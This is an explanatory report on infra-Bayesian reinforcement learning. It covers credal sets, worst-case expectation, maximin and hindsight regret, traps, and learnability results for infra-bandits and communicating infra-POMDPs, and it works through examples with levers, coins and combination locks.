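# Regret bounds for infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agents

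## What is an infra-Bayesian agent, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn to collect reward by trial and error. An infra-Bayesian agent is a reinforcement learning agent whose hypotheses are deliberately incomplete. Each hypothesis specifies some features of the agent's surroundings and leaves the rest open. The agent rates a plan by the reward the plan guarantees no matter how the unspecified features turn out. Performance guarantees for such agents usually take the form of regret bounds, which are upper limits on the reward an agent loses by having to learn about its surroundings rather than knowing them from the start.

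Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the framework in 2020, in a series of online essays that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel signed it as Diffractor). It grew out of Kosoy's research agenda on the learning theory of AI alignment. The essays' notation is now out of date, and Kosoy and Appel refer newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

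### The classical picture

At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation, and a known function of the two gives the reward. The history is the record of actions and observations so far. An *environment* is a rule that gives a probability distribution over the next observation, given any history and next action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action after any history. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of each history, and therefore the agent's expected reward.

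Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) illustrates this with a bird in front of three levers, each of which releases seeds with a probability the bird does not know. Environments can also have memory. For example, a lever might always release seeds if the bird pressed a different lever last time, but only half the time otherwise.

A Bayesian agent starts with a class of candidate environments and a *prior*, a set of weights on them that add up to 1. After each observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the weights. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of the observation under that candidate, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the candidates by weight.

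The classical guarantees for such an agent rest on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is one of the candidates and has positive weight. Under this assumption, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins ensures that the agent's predictions about the policy it is following converge to the truth, though its beliefs about what would have happened under other policies can stay wrong forever. If realizability fails, Bayes' rule still produces weights, but they may be of little use.

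*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example with coins. An agent assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n flips, its probability for heads on the next flip is (h+1)/(n+2). If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, the agent's probability approaches one half, which misses the pattern but is the best that any fixed bias can do. If the runs instead double in length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the agent does worse. After those fifteen flips it gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 65%, but the next sixteen flips are heads. It then gives heads a probability of two thirds, but the next thirty-two flips are tails. In each new run, the agent favors the wrong outcome for longer than before, and more data does not fix this.

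### Why a small agent cannot count on realizability

For an agent in the physical world, it looks hopeless to avoid this trouble by choosing a large enough class of candidates. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that an exact description of the world would need an astronomically large set of states. Running that description would take far more computing power than the agent has. The agent is also part of the world, so a complete hypothesis would have to include a complete model of the agent as well as everything else, and the agent would have to run it on its own hardware. Gelb calls this obstacle irreflexivity.

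Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, formalize the intuition by treating the agent as a small automaton inside a world that can carry out any computation, such as an infinite grid of cells running Conway's Game of Life. The agent occupies a finite patch of the grid, and the size of the patch limits its memory and computing capacity. Enlarging the agent does not remove the limit, because the world always has more capacity than any agent inside it. They address the same difficulty as the infra-Bayesian approach, but their remedy is an agent that never stops adapting.

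Other agents cause a further problem, even when the rest of the world is simple. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game whose rules both know, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob faces an opponent that his hypotheses do not cover. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), finding a general and natural class that includes the learner's own strategy is still an open problem, despite some progress.

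A reader of Gelb's essay offered a counterexample to the idea that a learner must be able to run the true hypothesis. An unknown function takes a network and returns a number. Under one hypothesis, the number is the size of the largest group of nodes that are all linked to each other, and under the other it is the size of the largest group with no links between its nodes. Both are very hard to compute on large networks, but the learner can tell the hypotheses apart with one query. If it submits a network of n nodes in which every pair is linked, the answer is n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. Kosoy replied under the same essay that such cases are contrived. Kosoy considers it extremely implausible that anyone will find a class that people can specify in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that also contains an exact description of the universe. This judgement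 is unproven, but it seems safe.

The standard fallback in learning theory is an agnostic guarantee, which assumes nothing about the environment and ensures only that the agent will do nearly as well as the best strategy in some class. According to Kosoy and Pathak, such guarantees usually require an infeasible amount of data in reinforcement learning. The infra-Bayesian approach still assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true, but it doesn't require a hypothesis to specify as much.

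### Credal sets and the worst case

Suppose a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A Bayesian would put a prior on that interval and, for a single bet, act on the average. The alternative is to keep the whole interval as a *credal set*, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains its boundary. The term comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one probability function.

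For a credal set Ψ and a reward r, the *worst-case expectation* is the lowest expected reward that any member of the set gives:

E_Ψ[r] = min_{μ∈Ψ} E_μ[r]

A bet that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case expectation of 0.4. A bet that pays 1 on tails has the same worst-case expectation, because the worst distribution for it in the set gives heads a probability of 0.6. The two values add up to 0.8, whereas under any single distribution the two expectations would add up to 1.

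This gap matches the Ellsberg paradox, a well-known finding about human choices that *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses to motivate credal sets. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People asked to price a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is a given colour usually price it lower for the second urn, whichever the colour. No prior can reproduce this, because the prices of the two bets on each urn would have to add up to $100. The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 can, because it gives a price of $40 for either colour from the second urn, compared with $50 from the first.

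Requiring the credal set to be convex does not change the worst-case expected reward, because a mixture of distributions has an expected reward between those of the distributions it mixes. Randomizing can help the agent, although it never helps a Bayesian. An agent that must bet on one side of the 0.4-to-0.6 coin can guarantee only 0.4 by picking a side, but it can guarantee 0.5 by tossing a separate fair coin to decide, provided that the choice from the credal set does not depend on the toss.

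There are two reasons to judge a policy by its worst-case expectation. In economics, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences. The more direct reason, for an agent that has to come with guarantees, is that the policy's expectation is at least this high under every distribution in the set.

### Laws and nature

We can extend the coin example to an interactive world by replacing single distributions with credal sets. In the simplest version, which Appel and Kosoy use, a hypothesis M maps each action a to a credal set M(a) of distributions over the next observation. An environment is consistent with M if, after every history, the distribution it gives for action a belongs to M(a). Pairing a policy with a consistent environment yields a distribution over whole histories, and the distributions from all consistent environments form the policy's credal set.

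The general form of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a *law*, a map that assigns to each policy a credal set over histories. A law is also called a "model", "belief function" or "crisp causal law". An ordinary environment is the special case in which every credal set has exactly one member. The value of a policy under a law is the worst-case expected total reward over the policy's credal set, and the best policy is the one with the highest value.

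One can imagine an opponent, *nature*, that picks a distribution from M(a) at each step after seeing the action. Its choice can change over time and depend on everything the agent has done so far. The coin above, unlike one with a fixed but unknown bias, may have a 0.6 chance of heads in the morning and 0.4 in the afternoon, or 0.4 exactly when the agent has bet on heads. Even a long run of flips may never reveal a single true value. Kosoy is explicit that the opponent is only a mathematical device for expressing caution about uncertainty that nobody can quantify. If the real world is not hostile, the agent gets at least the worst-case guarantee and often more.

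Kosoy's traffic example shows how such a hypothesis might arise in practice. Each day, a controller sets the durations of traffic lights in a small city where one road runs from a residential district to the beach, another from the same district to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected traffic on the crossing road and the expected total of beach and cinema trips are both unknown constants. How the trips divide between beach and cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the weather, the films showing, or the light settings themselves. Each pair of values for the two constants gives one law. The controller has to learn which pair is right, but it never assigns a probability to the division of trips, which is up to nature.

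### A law that is true without a full model

A smaller example, which can be calculated in full, is a bird with two levers. Each observation records whether seeds came out and whether a second bird is in sight, and seeds give a reward of 1. Under the law L, lever 1 releases seeds with probability 0.7 after every history, and everything else is left open. For lever 1, the credal set contains every distribution over the four possible observations that gives seeds a total probability of 0.7. For lever 2, it contains every distribution over those observations.

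Very different environments satisfy L. Lever 2 may never give seeds, or it may give them nine times out of ten. It may give them only when the second bird was in sight a moment earlier, where the second bird's appearances depend in some complicated way on what the first bird has been doing. Lever 2 may also be wired to a computer that predicts the first bird's next press and withholds seeds based on that prediction. The first bird could never write down that last environment as a hypothesis, but it doesn't need to, because L is still true there.

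Suppose that the bird presses twice. If it presses lever 1 and then lever 2, the probability of seeds on the second press can be any value a after a success and any value b after a failure. The expected reward is 0.7 + 0.7a + 0.3b, which has a minimum of 0.7 at a = b = 0. Pressing lever 1 twice guarantees an expected reward of 1.4, and pressing lever 2 twice guarantees 0. The best policy under L is therefore to press lever 1 both times, and its expected reward is 1.4 in every environment on the list, including the one with the computer.

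A bird with this guarantee can still miss out on reward. In the environment where lever 2 pays nine times out of ten, a bird that keeps to lever 1 gives up 0.2 per press, and nothing in L gives it a reason to try lever 2. A richer class that also contained a law under which lever 2 pays with probability at least 0.9 would give it that reason. Both laws are true in that environment, which the definitions allow, and the second guarantees more reward. Learnability is the question of whether an agent can discover this without losing much reward on the way.

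Infra-Bayesianism still requires a form of realizability, because some law in the class has to be true. L, for example, becomes false on the day lever 1 rusts. The law that leaves everything open is true in every environment but guarantees nothing, so the agent needs a law that is both true and informative. Appel and Kosoy call this assumption much weaker and more realistic than the classical one. How often a class that people can write down will contain such a law is an empirical question.

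An infra-Bayesian agent thus has two layers of uncertainty: which law is true, and what happens within that law. It may hold a prior over laws and average their worst-case expectations, weighted by that prior. Alternatively, its designers may drop the prior and require good performance under every law in the class. Within each law, the agent assigns no weights to the possibilities and considers only the worst case. The usual performance measure is maximin regret, which is how far the agent falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true law. If every credal set has a single member, an agent with a prior is an ordinary Bayesian.

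Credal sets are the "crisp" case of a broader notion, the infradistribution. Each member of an infradistribution combines a distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b, and assigns a reward r the value λE_μ[r] + b. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the offset carries forward the value of possibilities that observation has ruled out, so that later choices agree with the original plan. Most regret theorems concern the crisp case.

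Some authors, including Gelb, use losses that agents minimize. In this report, agents maximize rewards. A loss ℓ between 0 and 1 becomes a reward of 1 − ℓ, so the highest expected loss in a credal set corresponds to the lowest expected reward.

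## How is regret defined when a hypothesis leaves part of the world open?

In classical reinforcement learning, regret is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment minus that of the agent's policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the agent does about as well per round as if it had known the environment from the start.

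A law does not single out a best policy in this sense, because the environments that satisfy it may favor different policies. It does single out a best guarantee. For a law M, let f^M(a) be the worst-case expected reward of action a over its credal set M(a). The highest of these numbers, max f^M, is the *maximin value* of M. Appel and Kosoy define the *maximin regret* of a policy π against M over T rounds as

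REG(π, M, T) = max_{θ consistent with M} ( T · max f^M − E_{θ,π}[r₁ + … + r_T] )

The term T · max f^M is the reward that an agent that knew M could guarantee by repeating the best action. This term is the same for every environment θ, so the maximum over θ occurs in the environment where π earns the least reward. If every credal set has a single member, the formula gives classical regret.

The worst environment for a learning agent need not give the minimum reward in every round. Nature can give high rewards for a poor action until the agent has come to rely on it, and then stop. The formula covers such environments because θ may depend on the whole history. Maximin regret is never negative, because nature can always give the minimum reward for whatever the agent does, and no policy can then get more than max f^M per round.

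Tasks with many steps fit the same formula if a whole episode counts as one round. The action is then a policy for the episode, and the observation is everything that happens during it. An average can hide a small chance of a very bad run, so Kosoy also defines a high-probability version of regret. For a chosen δ, it is the smallest ρ such that the shortfall reaches ρ with probability at most δ, whatever nature does.

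### Two arms and two true laws

Suppose that a success gives a reward of 1 and a failure gives 0. Under the law M₁, arm a succeeds with probability at least 0.6, and arm b succeeds with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9 that may change from round to round. The worst-case expected rewards are 0.6 for arm a and 0.2 for arm b, so the maximin value is 0.6. An agent that always pulls arm a gets an expected reward of at least 0.6 per round in every environment consistent with M₁, so its maximin regret is zero. Each pull of arm b could add 0.4 to the regret.

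Suppose that in the true environment action *a* succeeds with probability 0.6 in every round and action *b* with probability 0.9. The agent still has no maximin regret, but over 1,000 rounds it earns about 600 from *a* when it could have earned about 900 from *b*. Its *hindsight regret*, the shortfall from the best fixed action or policy judged after the fact, is 0.3 a round.

Under a second law, M₂, b succeeds with probability at least 0.85 and a is left open. M₂ is also true in this environment, and its maximin value is 0.85. The agent that always pulls a falls short of that value by 0.25 per round. Its maximin regret against M₂ is higher, at 0.85 per round, because M₂ allows a to have zero probability of success. An agent with low regret against both laws has to find out that b is good, and also be able to go back to a without losing much reward, in case M₁ is true and b succeeds with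 probability only 0.2.

When several laws are true at once, the agent has to match the best guarantee among them. If its regret against every law in the class is at most R, then its expected total reward in an environment θ is at least

T · (the highest max f^M among the laws M that are true in θ) − R

This follows because the regret bound holds for each true law separately, including the one with the highest maximin value. Appel and Kosoy conclude that a low-regret agent will exploit environments that are not hostile. How well it exploits them depends on the class. In the example, the agent can count on about 0.85 a round rather than 0.9. Adding more laws of the form "b succeeds with probability at least c" to the class would narrow the gap.

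A larger class usually makes R larger too. Kosoy warns that regret bounds are often poor even in simple examples where each law is just an inequality on the expected reward. This is less of a worry here because there are only a few arms, which ordinary adversarial bandit algorithms can handle.

The guarantee also covers each law separately, not what the laws imply together. For example, one arm might yield a red ticket, a blue ticket or nothing, with either ticket paying 1, while another arm always pays 0.5. Under one law, the chance of a red ticket is at least 0.4, and under another, the chance of a blue ticket is at least 0.4. If both laws are true, the ticket arm pays at least 0.8 on average. But each law alone guarantees only 0.4 from that arm, so an agent that always takes the 0.5 has no regret against either. The class would have to include the law that combines the two to push the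 agent towards the ticket arm.

### Why hindsight is too strict a standard

Adversarial learning theory normally uses hindsight regret, which would count the 0.3 a round in the example as a loss. Kosoy notes that hindsight may not have a clear meaning for credal sets, because nature chooses an outcome only for the action the agent takes. The rewards for the other actions are therefore undetermined. One can avoid this problem by treating nature as an opponent with a definite policy in each episode, and calculating the reward the best fixed policy would have received against those same opponent policies. In tasks with several steps, however, hindsight regret can then be impossible to keep low.

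*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proved this for games in which two players' actions together determine the reward and the next state. The learner sees the states and its own rewards, but not the opponent's actions. Such a game is equivalent to a robust Markov decision process, or infra-MDP, in which nature picks the distribution of the next state from a credal set.

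Their hard case works like a combination lock. Each episode has H steps, and the learner chooses between two actions at each step. A hidden code X of H binary digits stays the same in every episode. Each step has two possible states, one on the path to the reward and one off it. A second string Y, which the opponent redraws at random for every episode, determines which state is on the path. The right action depends only on the current state and one digit of X, so a policy with X built in gets the high reward in every episode.

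A learner that does not know X sees states that look random whatever it does, so it cannot tell how far it got before its first mistake. The only useful feedback is the reward at the end, which requires all H actions to be right. The learner has to search through 2^H codes as if each were a separate arm of a bandit. Over K episodes, the hindsight regret of any algorithm is at least of order

min{ √(2^H · K), K }

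The learner therefore loses a constant amount per episode until K is of order 2^H, about a million for 20-step episodes. More computing power does not help, because the learner lacks the information.

The lock causes no such trouble for maximin regret. Any given policy opens the lock for only about one code in 2^H, and the opponent may use any code, so no policy can guarantee a better chance than that. A learner that never opens the lock therefore has almost no maximin regret. Appel and Kosoy cite Tian and colleagues' theorem as their reason for comparing the agent with the maximin value.

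*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives a simpler game in which no learner can match the best policy chosen in hindsight. Both players choose 0 or 1 at each of H steps, and the learner earns 1 if the two choices match at the last step. The opponent tosses a fair coin for every move, so no learner can expect more than 1/2 per episode. But a policy written after the fact can identify each episode by the opponent's first H−1 moves and then play the matching last move. If there are fewer than 2^(H−2) episodes, most of these openings occur only once, and the policy scores at least 3/4 per episode. Every learner therefore has a hindsight regret of at least 1/4 per episode, because the policy it is compared with was built from coin tosses that no learner could predict.

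The lock is a harder case for maximin regret, because its code is a real regularity that an agent with low maximin regret may never find.

### What the agent gives up

An agent with low maximin regret need not exploit nature's weaknesses unless some law in its class describes them. Kosoy describes this weaker notion of regret as the drawback of the approach. In return, the theory can handle infinitely many arms whose rewards follow no regular pattern, where adversarial bandit methods do not apply.

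*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes the empirical Nash value, a standard between the maximin value and hindsight. It is the reward the learner could guarantee if the opponent were restricted, in each state, to the policies it used there during the K episodes. Against an opponent that never changes its policy, regret by this standard equals hindsight regret. The standard becomes easier to meet as the opponent's behavior becomes more varied.

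In the two-arm example, the empirical Nash value is 0.9 per round if b always succeeds with probability 0.9. If b's probability drops to 0.2 in one round out of ten, the value falls to 0.6, because the opponent has shown that it can make b bad, leaving a as the only safe choice. Always choosing b would still have earned an average of 0.83 per round. The new standard thus rewards the learner for exploiting an opponent that is consistently weak, but not one that is weak only most of the time.

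The follow-up paper *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose regret by this standard grows only as √K, apart from logarithmic factors, against any opponent. The bound is polynomial in the episode length, so the exponential barrier does not extend to this intermediate standard. The algorithm is impractical as it stands because its running time and memory grow exponentially with the number of states.

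Liu and colleagues point out another way in which these game-theoretic standards are stricter than Appel and Kosoy's. Both players in the games move at the same time, whereas Appel and Kosoy let nature respond to the agent's current action. On the 0.4-to-0.6 coin, the agent can guarantee 0.5 if nature must choose before seeing the bet, but only 0.4 if nature sees the bet first. An agent that earns 0.4 per round has no regret by Appel and Kosoy's definition, but has a regret of 0.1 per round by the game-theoretic one. A regret bound for one setting therefore does not carry over to the other without further argument.

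### Every law, or the average law?

Maximin regret concerns a single law, so a guarantee for a whole class has to combine the regrets against its members. A *uniform bound* limits the largest of them:

max_M REG(π, M, T) ≤ R(T)

*Bayes regret* instead averages them with the weights ζ(M) of a prior:

Σ_M ζ(M) · REG(π, M, T)

Suppose a policy has a regret of 10 against one law with weight 0.99 and 500 against another with weight 0.01. Its Bayes regret is 14.9, but any uniform bound on its regret must be at least 500.

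In the long run, an agent that learns by one of the two measures also learns by the other. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, states the classical result for a countable class in which every hypothesis has positive weight. As the agent becomes more patient, its average Bayes regret goes to zero exactly when its average regret goes to zero for each hypothesis. The same reasoning works for laws, because maximin regret is never negative and so regret under one law cannot cancel regret under another. At any finite time, however, an agent with small Bayes regret may still have large regret against a law with little weight.

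There is also a version that includes both. An *infraprior* is a credal set Z of priors over laws, and the corresponding regret is the highest Bayes regret that any prior in Z gives:

max_{ζ∈Z} Σ_M ζ(M) · REG(π, M, T)

If Z contains one prior, this regret is Bayes regret. If Z contains every prior, it is the largest regret under any law in the class, because one of those priors puts all its weight on that law.

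In the comments on Gelb's 2025 essay about credal sets and learnability, a reader found it odd that the Bayesian version weights the laws by probability, as if chance decided which one held, but then assumes the worst within each law. The reader asked why an agent that can put probabilities on laws shouldn't put them on everything, or why an agent that has to be cautious shouldn't also be cautious about the laws.

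Kosoy replied that averaged and worst-case regret are both standard in classical theory, and that the infra-Bayesian versions are direct analogues. Kosoy added that the averaged version is optional (Kosoy's papers with Appel prove only uniform bounds) and that anyone who wants to be cautious about the laws too can use an infraprior. Kosoy also argued that Bayes regret is a natural measure of how well an agent learns. If an agent's score is its worst-case expected reward averaged over the prior, Bayes regret is the difference between its score and that of an agent that already knows the right law.

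The last point explains what Bayes regret measures, but not where the weights come from. The reader asked how one can justify assigning probabilities to laws when the truth lies outside the class. Kosoy answered that the class probably contains a useful law that describes the truth more coarsely. One could start with an intractable prior that favors simple, complete hypotheses, then replace each hypothesis with a tractable law that is true under it and give the law that hypothesis's weight.

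This answer also addresses a difficulty in the two-arm example. M₁ and M₂ are both true there, so their weights cannot be the probabilities that one or the other is *the* true law. Under Kosoy's construction, the weight of M₁ is the total probability of the complete hypotheses that M₁ replaces, which makes sense even if M₂ is also true. But nobody can compute those weights, because the original prior is intractable. On Kosoy's other reading, the weights are a design choice about how much regret against each law matters, so having two true laws is largely no longer a problem. Complex laws get less weight because an agent should be expected to take longer to learn them.

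Vinayak Pathak, a commenter on Gelb's earlier essay, suggested using credal sets differently. Each hypothesis would remain a complete environment with classical regret, and the agent would have a credal set of priors over the hypotheses. Averaged and worst-case regret are special cases of this approach too. Kosoy objected that it does not address non-realizability, and Pathak agreed.

The two-arm example shows why the proposal fails. If the class contains only a few environments, the true one is probably missing, however cautiously the agent weights the rest. If the class instead contains every environment that M₁ allows, it includes one where b gives a reward of 0.9 forever if the agent's first pull was b, and 0.2 forever otherwise. It also includes one where b gives 0.9 forever if the first pull was a, and 0.2 forever otherwise. Arm a gives 0.6 in both. Whichever arm the agent pulls first,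 it loses its chance at 0.9 in one of these environments, so no policy has low classical regret in both. When regret is measured against M₁ itself, an agent that always pulls a has no regret in either.

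## Which classes of hypotheses can be learned at all?

Looking for a regret bound makes sense only if some agent can keep its regret small under every law in the class. Learnability is the weakest useful form of this requirement. It requires only that the share of reward the agent loses goes to zero, however slowly, as the agent becomes more patient.

An agent's patience is its discount factor γ, a number below 1. The agent values a reward r_n at step n at γⁿ times its face value, so its normalized total reward is

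U_γ = (1−γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

This lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does. Let V_γ(π, Λ) be the worst-case expectation of U_γ for a policy π under a law Λ. The regret of π is then

Reg_γ(π, Λ) = max_{π′} V_γ(π′, Λ) − V_γ(π, Λ)

A class of laws is *learnable* if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each γ, such that for every law Λ in the class, Reg_γ(π_γ, Λ) tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. The definition does not require any particular rate of convergence.

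The definition works because early mistakes reduce total reward less as γ approaches 1. An agent that earns nothing in its first n steps loses at most 1−γⁿ of the maximum reward. For n = 100, that is 63% at γ = 0.99 but only 1% at γ = 0.9999. The agent may also know γ from the start and plan its exploration around it, which is why Gelb calls this "non-anytime" learnability.

### Traps

The loss from some mistakes never becomes small. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives an example from Marcus Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In one environment, an agent that goes left on its first move enters heaven and gets a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it goes right, it enters hell and gets 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two directions.

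Suppose an agent goes left with probability p. Its regret is 1−p in the first environment and p in the second. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, however patient the agent is, and no family of policies can learn the pair. Each environment is learnable on its own, because an agent that knows which one it is in can go in the correct direction. A *trap* is a state, like hell here, that permanently keeps regret away from zero.

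Infra-Bayesian agents fail on this pair too, since every environment is a law whose credal sets have one member each. One could replace the two hypotheses with a single law that leaves open which side is heaven. Any class with only one law is learnable, because the agent can start with the best policy for that law. But regret is then measured against the reward this policy guarantees, which is at most half of what is available, and the agent can still end up in hell.

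Traps are common when other agents have memories. *Infra-Bayesian Haggling*, an essay on infra-Bayesian agents in repeated games, gives the example of Grim, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects forever. Suppose the agent earns 2 per round if both players cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 3 if it defects while the opponent cooperates. Suppose also that a second hypothesis says the opponent always cooperates. The two opponents look identical until the agent defects. An agent that never defects loses 1 per round against the second opponent, and one that defects early loses about 1 per round against Grim. Defecting later reduces the loss against Grim but increases the loss against the other opponent. As γ approaches 1, the two regrets still add up to at least about 1.

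Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when its hypotheses contain traps. This is a serious gap, since the physical world is full of irreversible events, such as death. The results below avoid the problem because they cover only classes where no short series of mistakes does much lasting harm.

### From finite classes to countable ones

A class of hypotheses is countable if its members can be listed as Λ₁, Λ₂, Λ₃ and so on. A countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is learnable.

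To prove this, take for each n a family of policies that learns the first n laws. This family has regret below 1/n on all n laws once γ exceeds some threshold g_n below 1. We can raise the thresholds so that they increase towards 1. An agent whose γ lies between g_n and g_{n+1} uses the policy from the nth family. Once γ has passed g_i, the agent's regret on any law Λ_i is below 1/n for an n that grows as γ approaches 1, so this regret tends to 0.

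In a simple example, an agent chooses between two levers. The safe lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Under the hypothesis G_n, the slow lever gives 0 for its first n presses and 1 for every press after that. Under the hypothesis Z, the slow lever always gives 0. If the class contains finitely many of these hypotheses, the agent can press the slow lever until the longest delay has passed, and the regret from doing so vanishes as γ tends to 1. The class that contains Z and G_n for every n is therefore also learnable.

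An agent that cares about roughly the next million steps might press the slow lever 1,000 times before giving up. It loses very little reward under Z, but under G_2000 it gives up too soon and loses about half its possible reward. A more patient agent tests for longer, and with enough patience it will test past any fixed delay. However, no agent can make its regret vanish for all delays at once, because the longer it tests, the more it loses if the lever never yields a reward. The class is therefore learnable but has no vanishing uniform regret bound.

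The example also shows why a law must not depend on γ. If the delay could be 1/(1−γ) presses, the test would take up about 63% of the agent's discounted lifetime, no matter how patient the agent is.

### Optimal policies learn whatever is learnable

The agent in this proof is a patchwork of other agents. A more natural candidate has a prior ζ over the laws and follows a policy that maximizes its average guarantee,

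Σ_i ζ(Λ_i) · V_γ(π, Λ_i)

Such a policy is called *infra-Bayes-optimal*. It is not obvious that one exists, because there are infinitely many policies and their scores might approach an upper limit without reaching it. For instance, suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, and first pressing a button at step n earns it 1 − 1/n per step from then on. Waiting longer is always better, but never pressing earns nothing, so no policy is best.

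Discounting prevents this. If two policies act identically for the first n steps, then in any environment they give the same probabilities to events in those steps, so their expected rewards differ by at most γⁿ. The same bound holds for their worst-case expected rewards under each law, and for the averages of these over laws. The score is therefore a continuous function of the policy, where two policies are close if they agree for many steps from the start.

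The space of policies is also compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a single policy. Since there are finitely many actions and observations, infinitely many policies in the sequence must share a first action. Infinitely many of those must also agree on what to do after every possible first observation, and so on through all later steps. Gelb derives compactness from Tychonoff's theorem, a general result in topology. Since a continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum, an infra-Bayes-optimal policy exists for every γ below 1.

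Such policies also learn, provided that the class is countable and learnable and the prior gives every law positive weight. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any family of policies that learns the class. Its Bayes regret tends to 0, because finitely many laws carry almost all of the prior weight, and for γ close enough to 1 the regret on each of those laws is tiny.
2. The infra-Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest Bayes regret of any policy, since Bayes regret is a constant minus the average guarantee. Its Bayes regret therefore tends to 0 too.
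3. No regret is negative, so the regret on a law Λ is at most the Bayes regret divided by ζ(Λ), which also tends to 0.

*Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* has the corresponding theorem for ordinary environments. The bound in the last step can be useless for laws with little weight. For example, a Bayes regret of 0.001 and a weight of 0.0001 give a bound of 10, although regret cannot exceed 1.

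The theorem means that if some learner exists for a class of laws, a designer does not have to find it. An infra-Bayes-optimal policy for any prior that includes every law in the class will also learn the class in the limit. Computing such a policy is usually intractable, so researchers also look for simpler strategies.

### Why nature gains nothing by deceiving a bandit learner

An *infra-bandit* is the simplest kind of law, with one fixed credal set per action, like the two-arm laws M₁ and M₂. Every countable class of infra-bandits with the same finite set of arms can be learned with a simple strategy.

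In most rounds, the agent pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. In the remaining rounds, it explores by pulling the arms in turn, regardless of their past rewards. Exploration becomes rarer over time but never stops. For example, the agent might explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which is 10% of the first hundred rounds but only 0.1% of the first million.

Nature may know this strategy and try to exploit it. Suppose that M₁ is true and nature keeps arm a at its minimum success rate of 60%. It sets arm b to its maximum of 90% for the first 1,000 pulls of b, and to its minimum of 20% after that. The agent will come to favor b and keep pulling it after the drop, until about 750 more pulls bring b's average down to 0.6. The agent then returns to a. By that point it has earned about 1,050 from 1,750 pulls of b, or 0.6 per pull, which is about what it would have earned from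 a.

The general argument is similar. Let v be the maximin value of the true law, and let a be an arm that guarantees it. Whatever nature has done before, each pull of a has an expected reward of at least v. After 2,000 pulls, the chance that a's average reward is more than 0.05 below v is less than 1 in 20,000, and further exploration reduces it.

When the agent last chose any other arm b for its average reward, rather than to explore, b's average was at least as high as a's. The agent had therefore earned at least about v per pull from b up to then, and it has since pulled b only to explore. Across all arms, the agent earns at least about v per round, apart from some early rounds and the shrinking share spent on exploration. The same holds for discounted reward when γ is close to 1, because discounted reward is a weighted mix of the averages up to each round, and nearly all the weight is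 then on late rounds.

The strategy never uses the list of hypotheses, so the argument works for uncountable classes too.

Continued exploration matters more here than in a classical bandit. If every arm had a fixed success probability, an agent could test the arms for long enough and then commit to the best one. Under M₁, nature can make b succeed 90% of the time during the test and 20% of the time afterwards. An agent that has committed to b then loses 0.4 in every remaining round. The agent that follows running averages is safe from this because it keeps checking whether its preferred arm is still the best.

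### Worlds with states

In an infra-bandit, the agent's past choices never change what the law allows. In most tasks they do, so the hypotheses need states. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. An *infra-POMDP* replaces the probabilities of the next state with a credal set, from which nature picks a distribution at each step.

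An infra-POMDP is *communicating* if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that takes it from one to the other with probability 1 whatever nature picks. Suppose two rooms are joined by a door that opens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 at each attempt. Even if nature always picks 0.1, the chance that the door is still shut after 100 attempts is about 1 in 40,000, and it tends to zero with more attempts, so the rooms communicate. If the interval ran from 0 to 0.9, they would not communicate, because nature could keep the door shut forever, even if the door opens easily in most environments consistent with the law.

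According to a theorem by Kosoy, any class of communicating infra-POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable, though a full proof does not appear to be public. Even-Dar and colleagues proved the classical counterpart, for ordinary POMDPs, in 2005.

The condition is stronger than necessary. Kosoy notes that it is enough for a hypothesis to be *resettable*, meaning that the agent can always force a return to the initial state, and that some weaker conditions also suffice. A building with a room that nature may or may not let the agent enter is not communicating, but it is resettable if the agent can always get back to the front door. The agent can then abandon a failed plan and start another without the failure limiting what it can achieve later. Grim is not resettable, because once the opponent stops cooperating, nothing the agent does can make it cooperate again.

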